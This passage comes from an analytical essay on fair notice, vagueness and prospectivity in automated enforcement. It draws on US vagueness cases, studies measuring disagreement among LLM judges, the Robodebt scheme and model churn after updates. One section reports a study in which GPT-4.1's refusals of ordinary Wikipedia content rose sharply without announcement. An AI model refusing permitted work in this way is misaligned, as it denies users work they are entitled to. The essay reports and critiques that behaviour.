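Hiding a classifier can even increase the deployer's own mistakes. Shao, Xie and Yang's *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models a decision-maker who keeps updating a classifier while people respond to a weighted average of its past versions. Each step back in time multiplies a version's weight by *γ*. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes 1/(1 − *γ*) times as many mistakes as under full disclosure, or ten times as many if *γ* is 0.9. Under other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same. People who respond to an outdated rule change their features in ways that may not help them, and the decision-maker sees only the altered features.

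These are worst-case results, and the model assumes that the decision-maker learns the truth after every decision, which a fraud agency rarely does. The paper therefore does not show that an agency should publish everything, though it does refute the idea that hiding a classifier is always safer.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study partial disclosure, in which the deployer publishes a set of possible classifiers that includes the real one. Cautious people then change their features only if the change would satisfy every classifier in the set. Hiding only the threshold has a limited effect, equivalent to making features harder to change, but hiding which of several classifiers is real can achieve more. In one test on artificial data, a classifier trained without regard to gaming was 62.9 percent accurate once people responded to it. One that anticipated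 gaming under full disclosure reached 88.4 percent, and a published set of three classifiers reached 99.2 percent. In another test, the burden on people who deserved a good result first fell as the set grew, then rose moderately.

The people in these experiments were simulated, and uncertainty about a rule can affect the people being judged as well as the deployer's accuracy. If a company published three possible versions of a prohibition, a careful driver would have to obey all three, including two the company never meant to enforce. Uncertainty about how the company checks for violations need not restrict the driver in this way.

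### Conduct rules and decision rules

In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen separates conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to respond. He imagines a world in which neither group can hear the rules addressed to the other. In that world, judges could excuse people who committed crimes under threat, and the public would keep trying to resist threats because they wouldn't know about the excuse.

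This suggests a compromise for automated systems, in which the deployer publishes the prohibition but keeps its detection methods secret. The benefits agency would announce the duty to declare earnings, and probably the wage comparison too, but say nothing about bank accounts. Honest claimants would lose no guidance, because nobody expects them to avoid changing banks. Tax authorities already publish the tax rules but not how they choose which returns to audit.

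The compromise works only while the secret rule is no harsher than the public one. In Dan-Cohen's example, the judges are more lenient than people expect, so nobody is punished for conduct the public rule permits. A secret detection rule can easily be harsher. Suppose the agency is short of staff and starts stopping payments to everyone who has changed banks twice, or its reviewers treat the flag as proof of hidden earnings. Claimants then lose money for changing banks, even though the published policy forbids only hidden earnings.

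Houston went further by defining an ineffective teacher as one whose score on the proxy was low enough. An excellent teacher with an index of −2.01 therefore could not show that the score was wrong about her. Berman gives a general reason to worry about substituting a proxy for the quality it is meant to measure. Models rely on correlations, so their errors are in some sense arbitrary, and people cannot plan their affairs around a model that nobody can explain to them.

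One way to tell whether a feature is a detection method or part of the prohibition is to ask whether the deployer would lift the penalty if the flagged person proved they had obeyed the published rule. If so, the feature only helps detect violations, and there may be a good case for keeping it secret. If not, the deployer should have published it as part of the prohibition. The answer has to come from how the deployer handles actual cases, since almost any agency will say that its flags are only leads.

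The distinction is harder to apply to language models, because a single prompt can contain both kinds of rule. An instruction to look more closely at accounts less than an hour old concerns detection. An instruction to treat any question about what a coroner would find as facilitating violence changes what the novelist may ask, so it belongs in the published policy. The threshold could be either kind of rule, depending on what the score measures. It works like a standard of proof if the score measures the model's confidence that she broke the rule, but it sets the limit of what she may do if the score measures how serious her conduct was. Many deployers probably could not say which their score measures.

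Secrecy about detection also tends to be temporary. Cofone and Strandburg mention a gang's meeting place, which is a good clue to drug dealing until the gang learns the police are watching it. Once serious offenders know a signal, the deployer has little reason to hide it from everyone else and should probably stop using it. Keeping a method from the public also differs from withholding it from someone who has been flagged and needs to respond.

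### Publishing a rule that nobody can read

A deployer may be willing to publish its rule and still be unable to put it into words. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, starts from the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, explains it and responds to comments. A reader can work out how an ordinary written rule would treat almost any imaginable case. With a complex machine-learning model this is impossible, even for its developers. Strandburg does not want to ban such models everywhere, but she thinks it would be worse to pretend that they are not rules. She would have agencies publish the parts that they can explain:

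- which questions the software decides and which it leaves to people;
- what each criterion means, and which outcome the model uses as a proxy for it;
- the features it uses;
- how officials should combine its output with other information.

Agencies would also record where the training data came from, how they tested the model and what the tests showed, and release this record on the same terms as other rulemaking records. Strandburg would keep the training data confidential to protect privacy, and might also withhold some technical details. She would not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the rest, and thinks agencies should refuse contracts that require such secrecy. In Houston, the public would have seen the district's rule for combining scores with other evidence and any tests of EVAAS, but teachers still would not have been able to recalculate their own scores.

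Her list may disclose too much for fraud detection, since it would include the bank-account feature. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this by assessing disclosure separately for each feature. Although Strandburg admits that her democratic arguments are weaker for private companies, whose users do not normally have a say in setting the goals, the novelist still needs to know the rule regardless of who wrote it.

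Releasing the model itself would not solve the problem. Strandburg describes a project in which researchers trained two kinds of model to estimate the risk to pneumonia patients. They could not interpret the more accurate kind. In the other, they found that asthma counted as a sign of low risk, because hospitals had routinely sent asthma patients to intensive care, where they did well. The more accurate model was trained on the same data and presumably had the same fault, but nobody could have found it by inspection.

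Examples of past decisions can make up for some of this. A platform could publish verdicts on borderline cases, remove identifying details, and update the set whenever it changed the model or the prompt. Evaders would study the examples too, which would be a reason to leave out those that depend on a feature like the bank account. But if the examples depend on the forbidden conduct itself, someone who studies them to stay just within the limit is obeying the rule.

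## Clear rules and how vagueness can be measured

Publishing a policy helps only if people can tell from its words what it forbids. The rule "Do not facilitate violence" is short and easy to remember, but a crime novelist can't tell from it whether she may ask how long a poison takes to act.

A rule is vague when it has borderline cases, meaning conduct that competent readers who know all the facts could reasonably place on either side. "Excessive use" is vague because no particular number of messages makes use excessive. People often confuse vagueness with three other properties:

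- **Ambiguity** means that an expression has two or more distinct meanings. "Sharing accounts" could mean lending a password or posting links to other people's profiles.
- **Generality** means that a rule covers many kinds of conduct. "Drivers must not carry animals" is very general and leaves little doubt.
- **Open texture** is H.L.A. Hart's term for the possibility that any rule will meet a case its drafters never imagined. Whoever bans vehicles from a park may not have thought about electric toy cars.

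Generality is not a defect in a rule, and Fuller's list requires it. Better drafting can reduce ambiguity and vagueness, but it can't remove open texture, because drafters can't foresee every case.

### The American vagueness cases

American courts refuse to enforce a penal law that is too vague, under a doctrine called void for vagueness, which they derive from the right to due process. The usual test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), which held that a law is void if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would disagree about how it applies. The Oklahoma law in that case required the state's contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work, and made each day's violation a separate crime. The state labor commissioner told a bridge builder that $3.20 a day was too little because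 the current rate was $3.60, but his own survey had found wages between $3.00 and $4.05, so there was no single current rate. The Court also thought two men walking away from the bridge would probably disagree about where the locality ended.

*Connally* is mainly about warning people, while the U.S. Supreme Court's *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) gives equal weight to what a vague law lets officials do. Jacksonville, Florida, could jail "vagrants" for up to 90 days, and its definition included "habitual loafers" and people strolling about "without any lawful purpose or object". Police arrested two white women and two Black men on their way from a restaurant to a nightclub and charged them with "prowling by auto". The officers denied that race had anything to do with it. Police charged another man with loitering for standing in a driveway, where they had ordered him to stand.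 The Court struck the ordinance down because it failed to give fair notice and encouraged arbitrary arrests.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave both rationales, fair warning and the prevention of arbitrary enforcement, in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). It added that vague laws also discourage lawful speech, since people who can't tell what is banned avoid more than they need to. But it upheld Rockford's ordinance, which banned willful noise beside a school if it "disturbs or tends to disturb" classes. Justice Marshall called the question close and wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". He found the ordinance clear enough because anyone can check whether a class has been disrupted, the noise had to be deliberate, and Illinois courts had already read similar wording narrowly. He contrasted it with a Cincinnati ordinance against gathering on the sidewalk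 in a manner "annoying" to passersby, which the Court had struck down because annoyance is entirely subjective.

A platform's ban on "misuse" is close to the Cincinnati ordinance, while a ban on deliberately sending so many messages that others can't use a chat room is closer to Rockford's.

In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a statute is not void for vagueness if it plainly covers a general class of offenses, even if some marginal cases are doubtful. But a law may be void even though it clearly applies to some cases. *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) concerned a definition of "crime of violence" that could get a noncitizen deported. Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of an offense and decide whether it carried a substantial risk of force, whatever the person had actually done. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that five federal appeals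 courts had found the definition too vague and one had disagreed. The Supreme Court then struck it down by five votes to four. The government had argued for a weaker test because deportation is not a criminal punishment. According to UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis*, a plurality of the justices rejected that argument in a part of the opinion that Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, did not join.

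Deployers' penalties are rarely criminal either, so the plurality's focus on how much the person stands to lose is more useful here.

### Regulated firms and ordinary users

Businesses usually get less protection from vague laws. As *Papachristou* explains, courts allow more leeway when a law regulates a narrow area of business, whereas "the average householder" is not alert to regulatory schemes. But businesses can still defend themselves by arguing that they lacked fair notice. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court reviewed a $25,000 fine that the Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on General Electric for how it disposed of a toxic chemical. The judges accepted the agency's reading of its regulations as permissible but canceled the fine. They asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty"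 from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not have done so, partly because offices within the agency disagreed about what the regulations meant.

Deployers tend to confuse whether they may interpret a rule a certain way with whether they may penalize someone who had no way to discover that interpretation. A platform may be entitled to read "facilitating violence" as covering questions about coroners, but that alone doesn't entitle it to close the account of a user who couldn't have known this. The platform can publish its interpretation, reopen the account and apply the rule to later conduct.

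These cases don't bind private platforms, but both rationales still apply. A driver can't avoid "unprofessional conduct" if the phrase could mean almost anything, and a manager who dislikes the driver can always use it against them. It would be odd if a company with a legal department could demand more certainty about the rules than a benefit claimant or someone using a chatbot at home.

### The case for standards

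Legal writers distinguish bright-line rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. Standards are usually vaguer, but bright-line rules inevitably catch some harmless conduct and miss some that is harmful. For example, a platform that bans any mention of poison blocks novelists, toxicologists and worried parents, but not a poisoner who asks about "cleaning products". Standards also let a deployer respond to a new kind of abuse without rewriting its policy.

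The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so detail is worthwhile when the same kind of conduct comes up often. Automated systems judge the same kinds of conduct millions of times, which favors detail. But language models have made standards much cheaper for deployers to apply without making the results easier for users to predict, so a deployer that counts only its own costs will choose standards too often.

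*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) accepts that broad principles can be worth having, but argues that their value depends on safeguards against misinterpretation. Courts have such safeguards in precedents, appeals and established methods of interpretation. Rockford's noise ordinance survived partly because earlier decisions had narrowed the meaning of similar words. A model that applies "be respectful" afresh to each conversation has no such decisions to draw on unless somebody supplies them.

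The best compromise is often a standard with examples and a few fixed exceptions. A policy could forbid "helping someone commit violence", state that fiction is allowed unless the user indicates a real target, and give ten examples of what is allowed and ten of what is forbidden.

### Measuring disagreement

The *Connally* test depends on whether readers would differ about how a law applies, and language models make that easy to estimate. He et al. rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models as requirements, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". They gave each requirement to five openly available models, with a real exchange between a user and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's reply complied.

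They measured disagreement by entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *y* is a verdict (yes or no) and *p*(*y*) is the share of judges who returned it. If four of five judges say yes, *D* = −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A five-judge panel can split in only three ways, apart from which side wins:

| Votes | Entropy in bits | Chance that two judges picked at random disagree |
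|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 3–2 | 0.97 | 60% |

The last column may matter more to the person being judged, since a deployer normally runs one model. When the models split 3–2, the judgment that person receives depends on which model the deployer bought.

He and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of these conversations and the five most disputed rules on the full set. For 20 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The two rules that split the panel most often required the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" (86 percent of conversations) and to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection from discrimination (94 percent). The equality rule had an average entropy of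 0.81, which implies that the models split 3–2 in roughly half of the conversations.

These figures probably overstate how vague a typical conduct rule would be. The models judged a chatbot's replies, not a person's conduct, and many of the rules require a reply to do something positive whether or not it is relevant. For example, if a rule requires replies to recognize a right to equality and someone asks for a soup recipe, one judge could decide that the rule doesn't apply because the subject never came up, while another could mark the recipe as a violation. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when a rule applies, which a policy should specify. The models were also modest for 2025, and stronger models might agree more.

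### Adding instructions and rewriting rules

He and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they told all five judges how to interpret the rule, using 12 strategies adapted from the methods American courts use to read statutes. One strategy is to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, another is to follow the rule's purpose, and a third is to treat anything a list leaves out as deliberately excluded. The table gives the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

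| Rule (shortened) | No instruction | Best of the 12 strategies | Worst of the 12 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Instructions usually reduced disagreement, but no strategy was best for every rule, and for two rules at least one strategy slightly increased it. The averages also obscure cases where judges who had agreed began to disagree. For the rule on humanity's benefit, He and colleagues compared the average drop in entropy where the judges had disagreed with the average rise where they had agreed. The drop was larger for only one of the 12 strategies. The best result for the equality rule, an average entropy of 0.55, is still equivalent to a 4–1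 split in about three out of four conversations.

The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and He and colleagues favored those that produced the least disagreement when a single judge model applied the 12 strategies in turn. For the five rules they rewrote, the best revisions lowered average entropy from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and for each of these revisions, most found no substantial change in meaning.

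One of those revisions replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably violates the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. The revision is sensible for a rule that carries penalties, since a ban on particular conduct is easier to obey than a duty to display an attitude. But it changes what the rule requires, and the deployer should make that change knowingly.

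Another revision shows how a rule's meaning can change when nobody checks. The original rule required the model to minimize long-term risks for humanity. The new version required every reply to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme, but the seven reviewers thought the rule's meaning had changed.

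### Principles that conflict

Some inconsistent verdicts come from clear principles that point in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied two datasets in which people had chosen the better or safer of two chatbot replies. They checked each pair of replies against 21 principles and sorted the pairs into three groups. In consensus cases, at least one principle favored one reply and none favored the other. In conflict cases, some principles favored one reply and some favored the other. In indifference cases, no principle favored either reply. Conflict cases made up 15 to 20 percent of pairs.

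They then proposed three measures of discretion, the latitude left to whoever makes the judgment:

- **Discretion arbitrariness** is the share of consensus cases in which a judge picks the reply that the principles oppose.
- **Principle supremacy** is how often a judge sides with one principle when it conflicts with another.
- **Discretion discrepancy** is how differently two judges rank the principles, from 0 (the same order) to 1 (the reverse order).

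Principle supremacy, the share of conflicts in which one principle prevails over another, would be particularly useful to users. Suppose a platform permits fiction and forbids instructions for violence, and the two principles conflict in 200 reviewed conversations. If the system applies the ban in 150 of them, the ban has a supremacy of 0.75 over the permission. Knowing this would give a novelist a much better idea of how the system might judge her writing than reading the two principles alone.

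On one dataset, human judges went against the consensus 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.65 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Buyl and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's figure means very little, because GPT-4o had also decided which reply each principle favored and so was being compared with its own judgments. For the same reason, the human figure may partly reflect GPT-4o's mistakes about the principles. A deployer that uses one model both to enforce a policy and to audit the enforcement will probably get a similarly flattering result.

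Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, builds on this work with a conceptual argument instead of new data. Razeghi argues that general principles need further judgment before they settle a case, and that a list of principles doesn't record how anyone made that judgment. Razeghi also warns that tests on a fixed set of stored replies can miss failures that appear only in the replies a model produces in use. The equivalent precaution for a flagging system is to test it on the conversations it judges in use, including long ones in which an early message changes the meaning of a later one.

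A single model can also be inconsistent. Palla and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's punctuation altered some moderation verdicts. A user's result can therefore depend on the layout of the prompt as well as the choice of model, the method of interpretation and the ranking of principles, none of which normally appear in the published policy.

### When judges agree and users are surprised

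Low entropy doesn't show that a rule gives fair warning. Suppose a company's private prompt tells the model to flag any message containing the word "coroner". Five models given that prompt would return identical verdicts, so the entropy would be zero, but a crime novelist using the platform would have no warning that the word was prohibited. This consistency limits arbitrary enforcement, the second of the two rationales in *Grayned*, but it doesn't provide fair warning, which is the first.

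Models can also agree because they share habits that the public lacks. On average, each of the five judges in He and colleagues' study favored broad readings based on a rule's purpose over narrow readings based on its wording. All five could therefore rule against a user who relied on the wording alone.

The result also depends on what counts as a reader. The equality rule caused the most disagreement of the 56 rules when five models applied it without instructions, but it was the most stable when one model applied it under 12 different strategies, with a maximum entropy of 0.029. A deployer that tested only its own model would have concluded that this was its clearest rule.

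High entropy is more informative than low entropy because if several capable readers have the same text and facts and still disagree, an ordinary person probably can't predict the outcome either. Weak models can disagree even over a clear rule, so someone should read a sample of the disputed cases before blaming the wording. When entropy is low, the check is to ask people outside the company to predict the verdicts from the published text.

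A low average can also hide many doubtful cases. A rule that divides the judges in 1 percent of conversations looks very clear, but on a platform with ten million conversations a day it leaves 100,000 a day in doubt. He et al. formally aim to minimize disagreement in the worst case, although their experiments used averages. The worst case is too strict a goal for fair notice, since *Harriss* allows for marginal doubts and somebody can always invent a puzzling example. It would be more useful to report the average, the share of real cases that split the judges, and the share of penalties that came from those cases. The last figure matters most, because a vague boundary is tolerable if the deployer only warns people near it and keeps account bans for conduct that every judge would flag.

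### Accounts flagged for "cyber abuse"

In 2026 some users disputed OpenAI's decisions to flag their accounts for "cyber abuse". Computer security is hard to cover in any policy because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. At the start of the year, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited using the company's services to compromise or breach someone else's system, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity".

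The policy clearly forbids stealing a stranger's passwords and clearly allows asking how to choose a strong one. But suppose a freelance tester, hired by a shop to look for weaknesses, pastes in the code of the shop's login page and asks for a working attack. The tester is breaching another party's system, but with that party's permission. The request is allowed if "malicious or abusive" describes the user's purpose, but may be forbidden, however good the purpose, if the phrase describes the kind of help requested. One sentence in the policy could resolve this ambiguity. The policy would still be vague about how much evidence of permission is enough, and about how far an explanation of a flaw can go before it amounts to an attack.

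A user's statement that the work was authorized is evidence of what that user thought the policy allowed. It can't settle whether the flag was wrong, because outsiders have neither the full conversation nor OpenAI's private instructions to its models. The user may have left something out. Both sides may also be accurate, if the user did authorized work that the rule OpenAI actually applies treats as abuse. In that case, the court's approach in *General Electric* seems right, and OpenAI could keep its interpretation, publish it, and restore the account.

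A clearer policy could allow testing on systems the user owns or has written permission to test, explain how to show that permission, and list the kinds of help that remain off limits even with permission. Attackers would learn to claim permission, so OpenAI would still have to check some of those claims. But honest testers would at least know before starting which documents to have ready and which requests to leave out.

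## Rules set in advance, and models that change

A clear rule doesn't help someone who acted before it existed, so Fuller's list includes prospectivity, the requirement that a rule apply only to later conduct. A deployer can breach this requirement by applying a new rule to old conduct, as an American regulator did to two television networks. It can also keep the rule but change what counts as proof, as Australia's government did when it demanded more than A$1.7 billion it had no legal right to. Or it can replace its model, which may change which conduct is allowed without anyone announcing the change or even noticing it.

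### A new rule for old broadcasts

American law bans "obscene, indecent, or profane language" on the air, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban. Under its 2001 guidelines, a key question was whether a program dwelt on the offending material or repeated it at length. According to Justia (2012), two live Fox broadcasts later included an isolated obscenity each, and an ABC drama showed an actress's nude buttocks for about seven seconds. In 2004, in an order about a different program, the FCC declared that even a fleeting expletive could break the law, and it then found that these earlier broadcasts had broken it.

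In *FCC v. Fox* (2012) the Supreme Court threw out these findings. According to FindLaw, the Court held that the FCC had changed its policy after the broadcasts and so had failed to give the networks "fair notice of what is prohibited". The Court did not stop the FCC from applying a stricter policy to later programs.

The FCC changed its interpretation of the statute while the wording stayed the same, and a deployer can likewise make a new rule without editing its policy. The FCC had not fined Fox, but this did not save its decision, because the finding could count against the network in later penalties. Many platforms similarly issue "strikes" that have no immediate effect on the user but bring the account closer to closure. If a strike rests on an interpretation the platform adopted after the user's post, it breaches prospectivity even though the penalty comes later.

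### Robodebt and a new standard of proof

Australia pays many benefits every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records are less detailed, because an employer may report one total for a whole year. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview in which a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, explained how the government used these totals. For years, officials had compared the totals with what recipients declared, and reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact pay dates.

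Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the department treated the mismatch itself as the evidence and asked the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient didn't reply, or agreed that the annual total was right, the system spread the total evenly across the period and calculated a debt. The first round covered 866,857 mismatches from the three financial years ending in 2013.

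Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights with no income. Suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rates were more complicated.)

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
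| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None claimed | A$200 |

Averaging creates an apparent overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights the person was on benefits, or A$5,200 in total. A standard 10 percent penalty would raise the demand to A$5,720, although the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

If *B*(*y*) is the benefit due on income *y*, an honest claimant's false debt is the sum of *B*(*yₜ*) − *B*(*ȳ*) over the fortnights *t* on benefits, where *yₜ* is actual income in fortnight *t* and *ȳ* is average fortnightly income. The debt is certain to be zero only if the claimant earned the same amount every fortnight.

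Averaging could also have charged a dishonest claimant too little. Someone who earned the same A$26,000 while on benefits, declared none of it, and claimed nothing for the rest of the year would owe A$7,800, because an income of A$2,000 leaves no benefit due. Averaging would give this person the same A$5,200 debt. The two people have identical annual totals, so a more capable model working from those totals could not have told them apart either.

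The example resembles the real case of Deanna Amato, quoted in Austaxpolicy, who worked full-time for the first half of a year and then stopped to study. The system averaged her earnings over the whole year. Irregular pay was also common. In 2014, about 53 percent of Australia's casual workers had earnings that varied from one pay period to the next, according to The Conversation.

### Payslips nobody had told them to keep

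People could clear themselves by showing what they had earned each fortnight, as far back as five years. When the scheme began, the department told people on its website that they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some people did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

Robodebt breached prospectivity as well as getting the arithmetic wrong. People had long been publicly required to declare their income, but the duty to prove each fortnight's income years later was new, and many could no longer comply by the time they heard of it. The department was also slow to reach former recipients, writing to them at old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on income averaging, or 76 percent of the people the online system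 had dealt with.

The government had no legal basis for these debts. In late 2014 lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not comply with the law, and a February 2015 memo to ministers said the plan would need legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same, which the Royal Commission called false. The penalty also presupposed that the person had failed to report a change in income, which nobody had established.

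Parliament could have tried to make Robodebt lawful by authorizing averaging. But the Commission pointed out that such a law would have had to retrospectively change the terms on which people had received benefits years before.

### How Robodebt ended

Members of an administrative tribunal repeatedly set aside debts based on averaging, but the department corrected those cases and kept using the method. It changed the practice only after Amato and another recipient went to court in 2019. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared that averaging could not prove Amato's debt. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". NACC (2026), Australia's anti-corruption commission, investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission and found that two had engaged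 in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the ombudsman. NACC did not refer either to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at a minimum of A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that from 381,000 people, and from 2020 it refunded the money and canceled the unpaid debts. A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation.

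Many of the people who repaid money they did not owe can get a fixed A$1,750 without evidence. Most others with a Robodebt can get A$1,000 if they show that it caused them some loss, and anyone seeking more must document their losses individually. One objector complained that this again demanded records people had been in no position to keep. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to run until March 2027 and the individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the case's funder is challenging a decision to halve its A$71 million commission.

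### Predictive churn

Robodebt began with a decision that ministers approved. A deployer can also change the rule it applies in practice by accepting a software update. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines predictive churn as the share of cases on which two successive models give different predictions.

Suppose the old and new versions of a detector are each right about 95 percent of people. On a yes-or-no question they can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong, so

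churn = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*o*

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates and *o* is the share of people both versions get wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, churn is zero. If their mistakes never overlap, it is 5 + 5 = 10 percent. Among a million people, 100,000 would then get a different verdict after the update, half of them newly right and half newly wrong, and the reported accuracy would still be 95 percent. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper limit and concludes that nobody can work out churn from accuracy alone.

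An update that improves accuracy can still harm particular people. If accuracy rises from 90 to 91 percent, churn (the share of cases where the two versions give different answers) may be anywhere from 1 to 19 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Deployers can't expect to eliminate negative flips. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found that doing so was infeasible even between successive stages of training a single model on a small dataset. It also cautions that forcing a new model to match the old one too closely prevents it from learning, and that some churn is welcome because it corrects mistakes.

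Measured changes in real systems vary widely. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly gave several models the same Wikipedia content. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, the share of Israel-related pages that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to handle rose from 20 to 60 percent without an announcement, so its response must have changed for at least 40 percent of those pages. Refusing a request is milder than accusing a user, but the same shift in a system that flags users would be a new rule. Results for related topics hardly moved, so an overall average could easily have hidden the change. OpenAI's separate moderation service, which developers use to screen content, stayed constant between its public updates, which suggests that silent changes are avoidable.

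Other evidence is more reassuring. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that newer models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, were highly consistent in labeling posts. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many equally accurate models exist, they can disagree about far fewer people than the worst case implies. When a person makes the final decision, some disagreement between models may never affect the outcome, although *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested this.

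The pattern of the changes matters as well as their number. In the moderation study, Gemini 3.5 labeled as "porn" some posts that Google's Gemma 4 had labeled "sexual" or "figurative". On a platform that allows the first two and bans the third, switching models would change the policy for one kind of writing, and writers would learn of the change by being penalized. The deployer should announce a consistent shift before enforcing it, because it is a new rule rather than the ordinary, random errors that better testing and appeals can reduce.

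### Running a better detector over old records

Prospectivity, the principle that rules must be set in advance, does not protect people from later detection of past violations. Suppose a platform has always forbidden people to post fake reviews from multiple accounts. Using a new model, it discovers that one man owns forty accounts that the old model had classified as belonging to forty customers. He could have known the rule when he wrote the reviews, so the platform may fairly act on them now, just as police may test old evidence with a new laboratory method.

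Now suppose the new model rescans old chats and flags the crime novelist's questions about poison, which the previous version had scored and passed. It has interpreted "facilitating violence" more broadly and found no new facts about her, so applying its verdict to her old chats would repeat the FCC's mistake.

Many cases will be harder to sort, because an old model may have missed a threat that any reader would have recognized. The deployer can test these cases by giving reviewers the full facts, the policy as it stood on the day of the conduct and any examples published by then, without telling them which model flagged it. If the reviewers agree that the conduct was a breach at the time, the new model has detected an old offense. If they would have allowed it, or can't agree, the deployer should apply the new reading only to later conduct.

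Even a better detector gives weaker grounds for a penalty when it is run on old records, because earlier checks may already have found most offenders. In the earlier example of a million benefit claimants, only 500 rule-breakers escaped the first detector. A second detector with the same error rates might catch 450 of them but would still flag 9,950 innocent people, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 31 percent for the first. Robodebt's planners overlooked this when they assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches meant as many debts. Officials had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years and had probably found most of the money.

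Rescanning with every new version adds to the danger. If each version wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people and the versions' errors are independent, ten scans will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, of innocent people at least once. Real versions share many errors, so the true figure would be lower, but it can still rise with each scan and cannot fall.

Time limits solve part of this problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover benefit debts, since it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. That limit would still have allowed most of Robodebt's demands for old payslips. A better limit for automated penalties would also depend on how long the deployer had told people to keep the evidence they would need.

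### Managing a change of model

A deployer can't ensure that it judges people only by rules set in advance unless it knows which rule applied on a given day. It therefore needs to store the exact model version, prompt, threshold and policy text with every flag. The model's name is not enough, because a model can change while keeping its name, as GPT-4.1 did. If a supplier can alter the model without notice, the deployer should use a fixed version or test the model regularly on the same cases.

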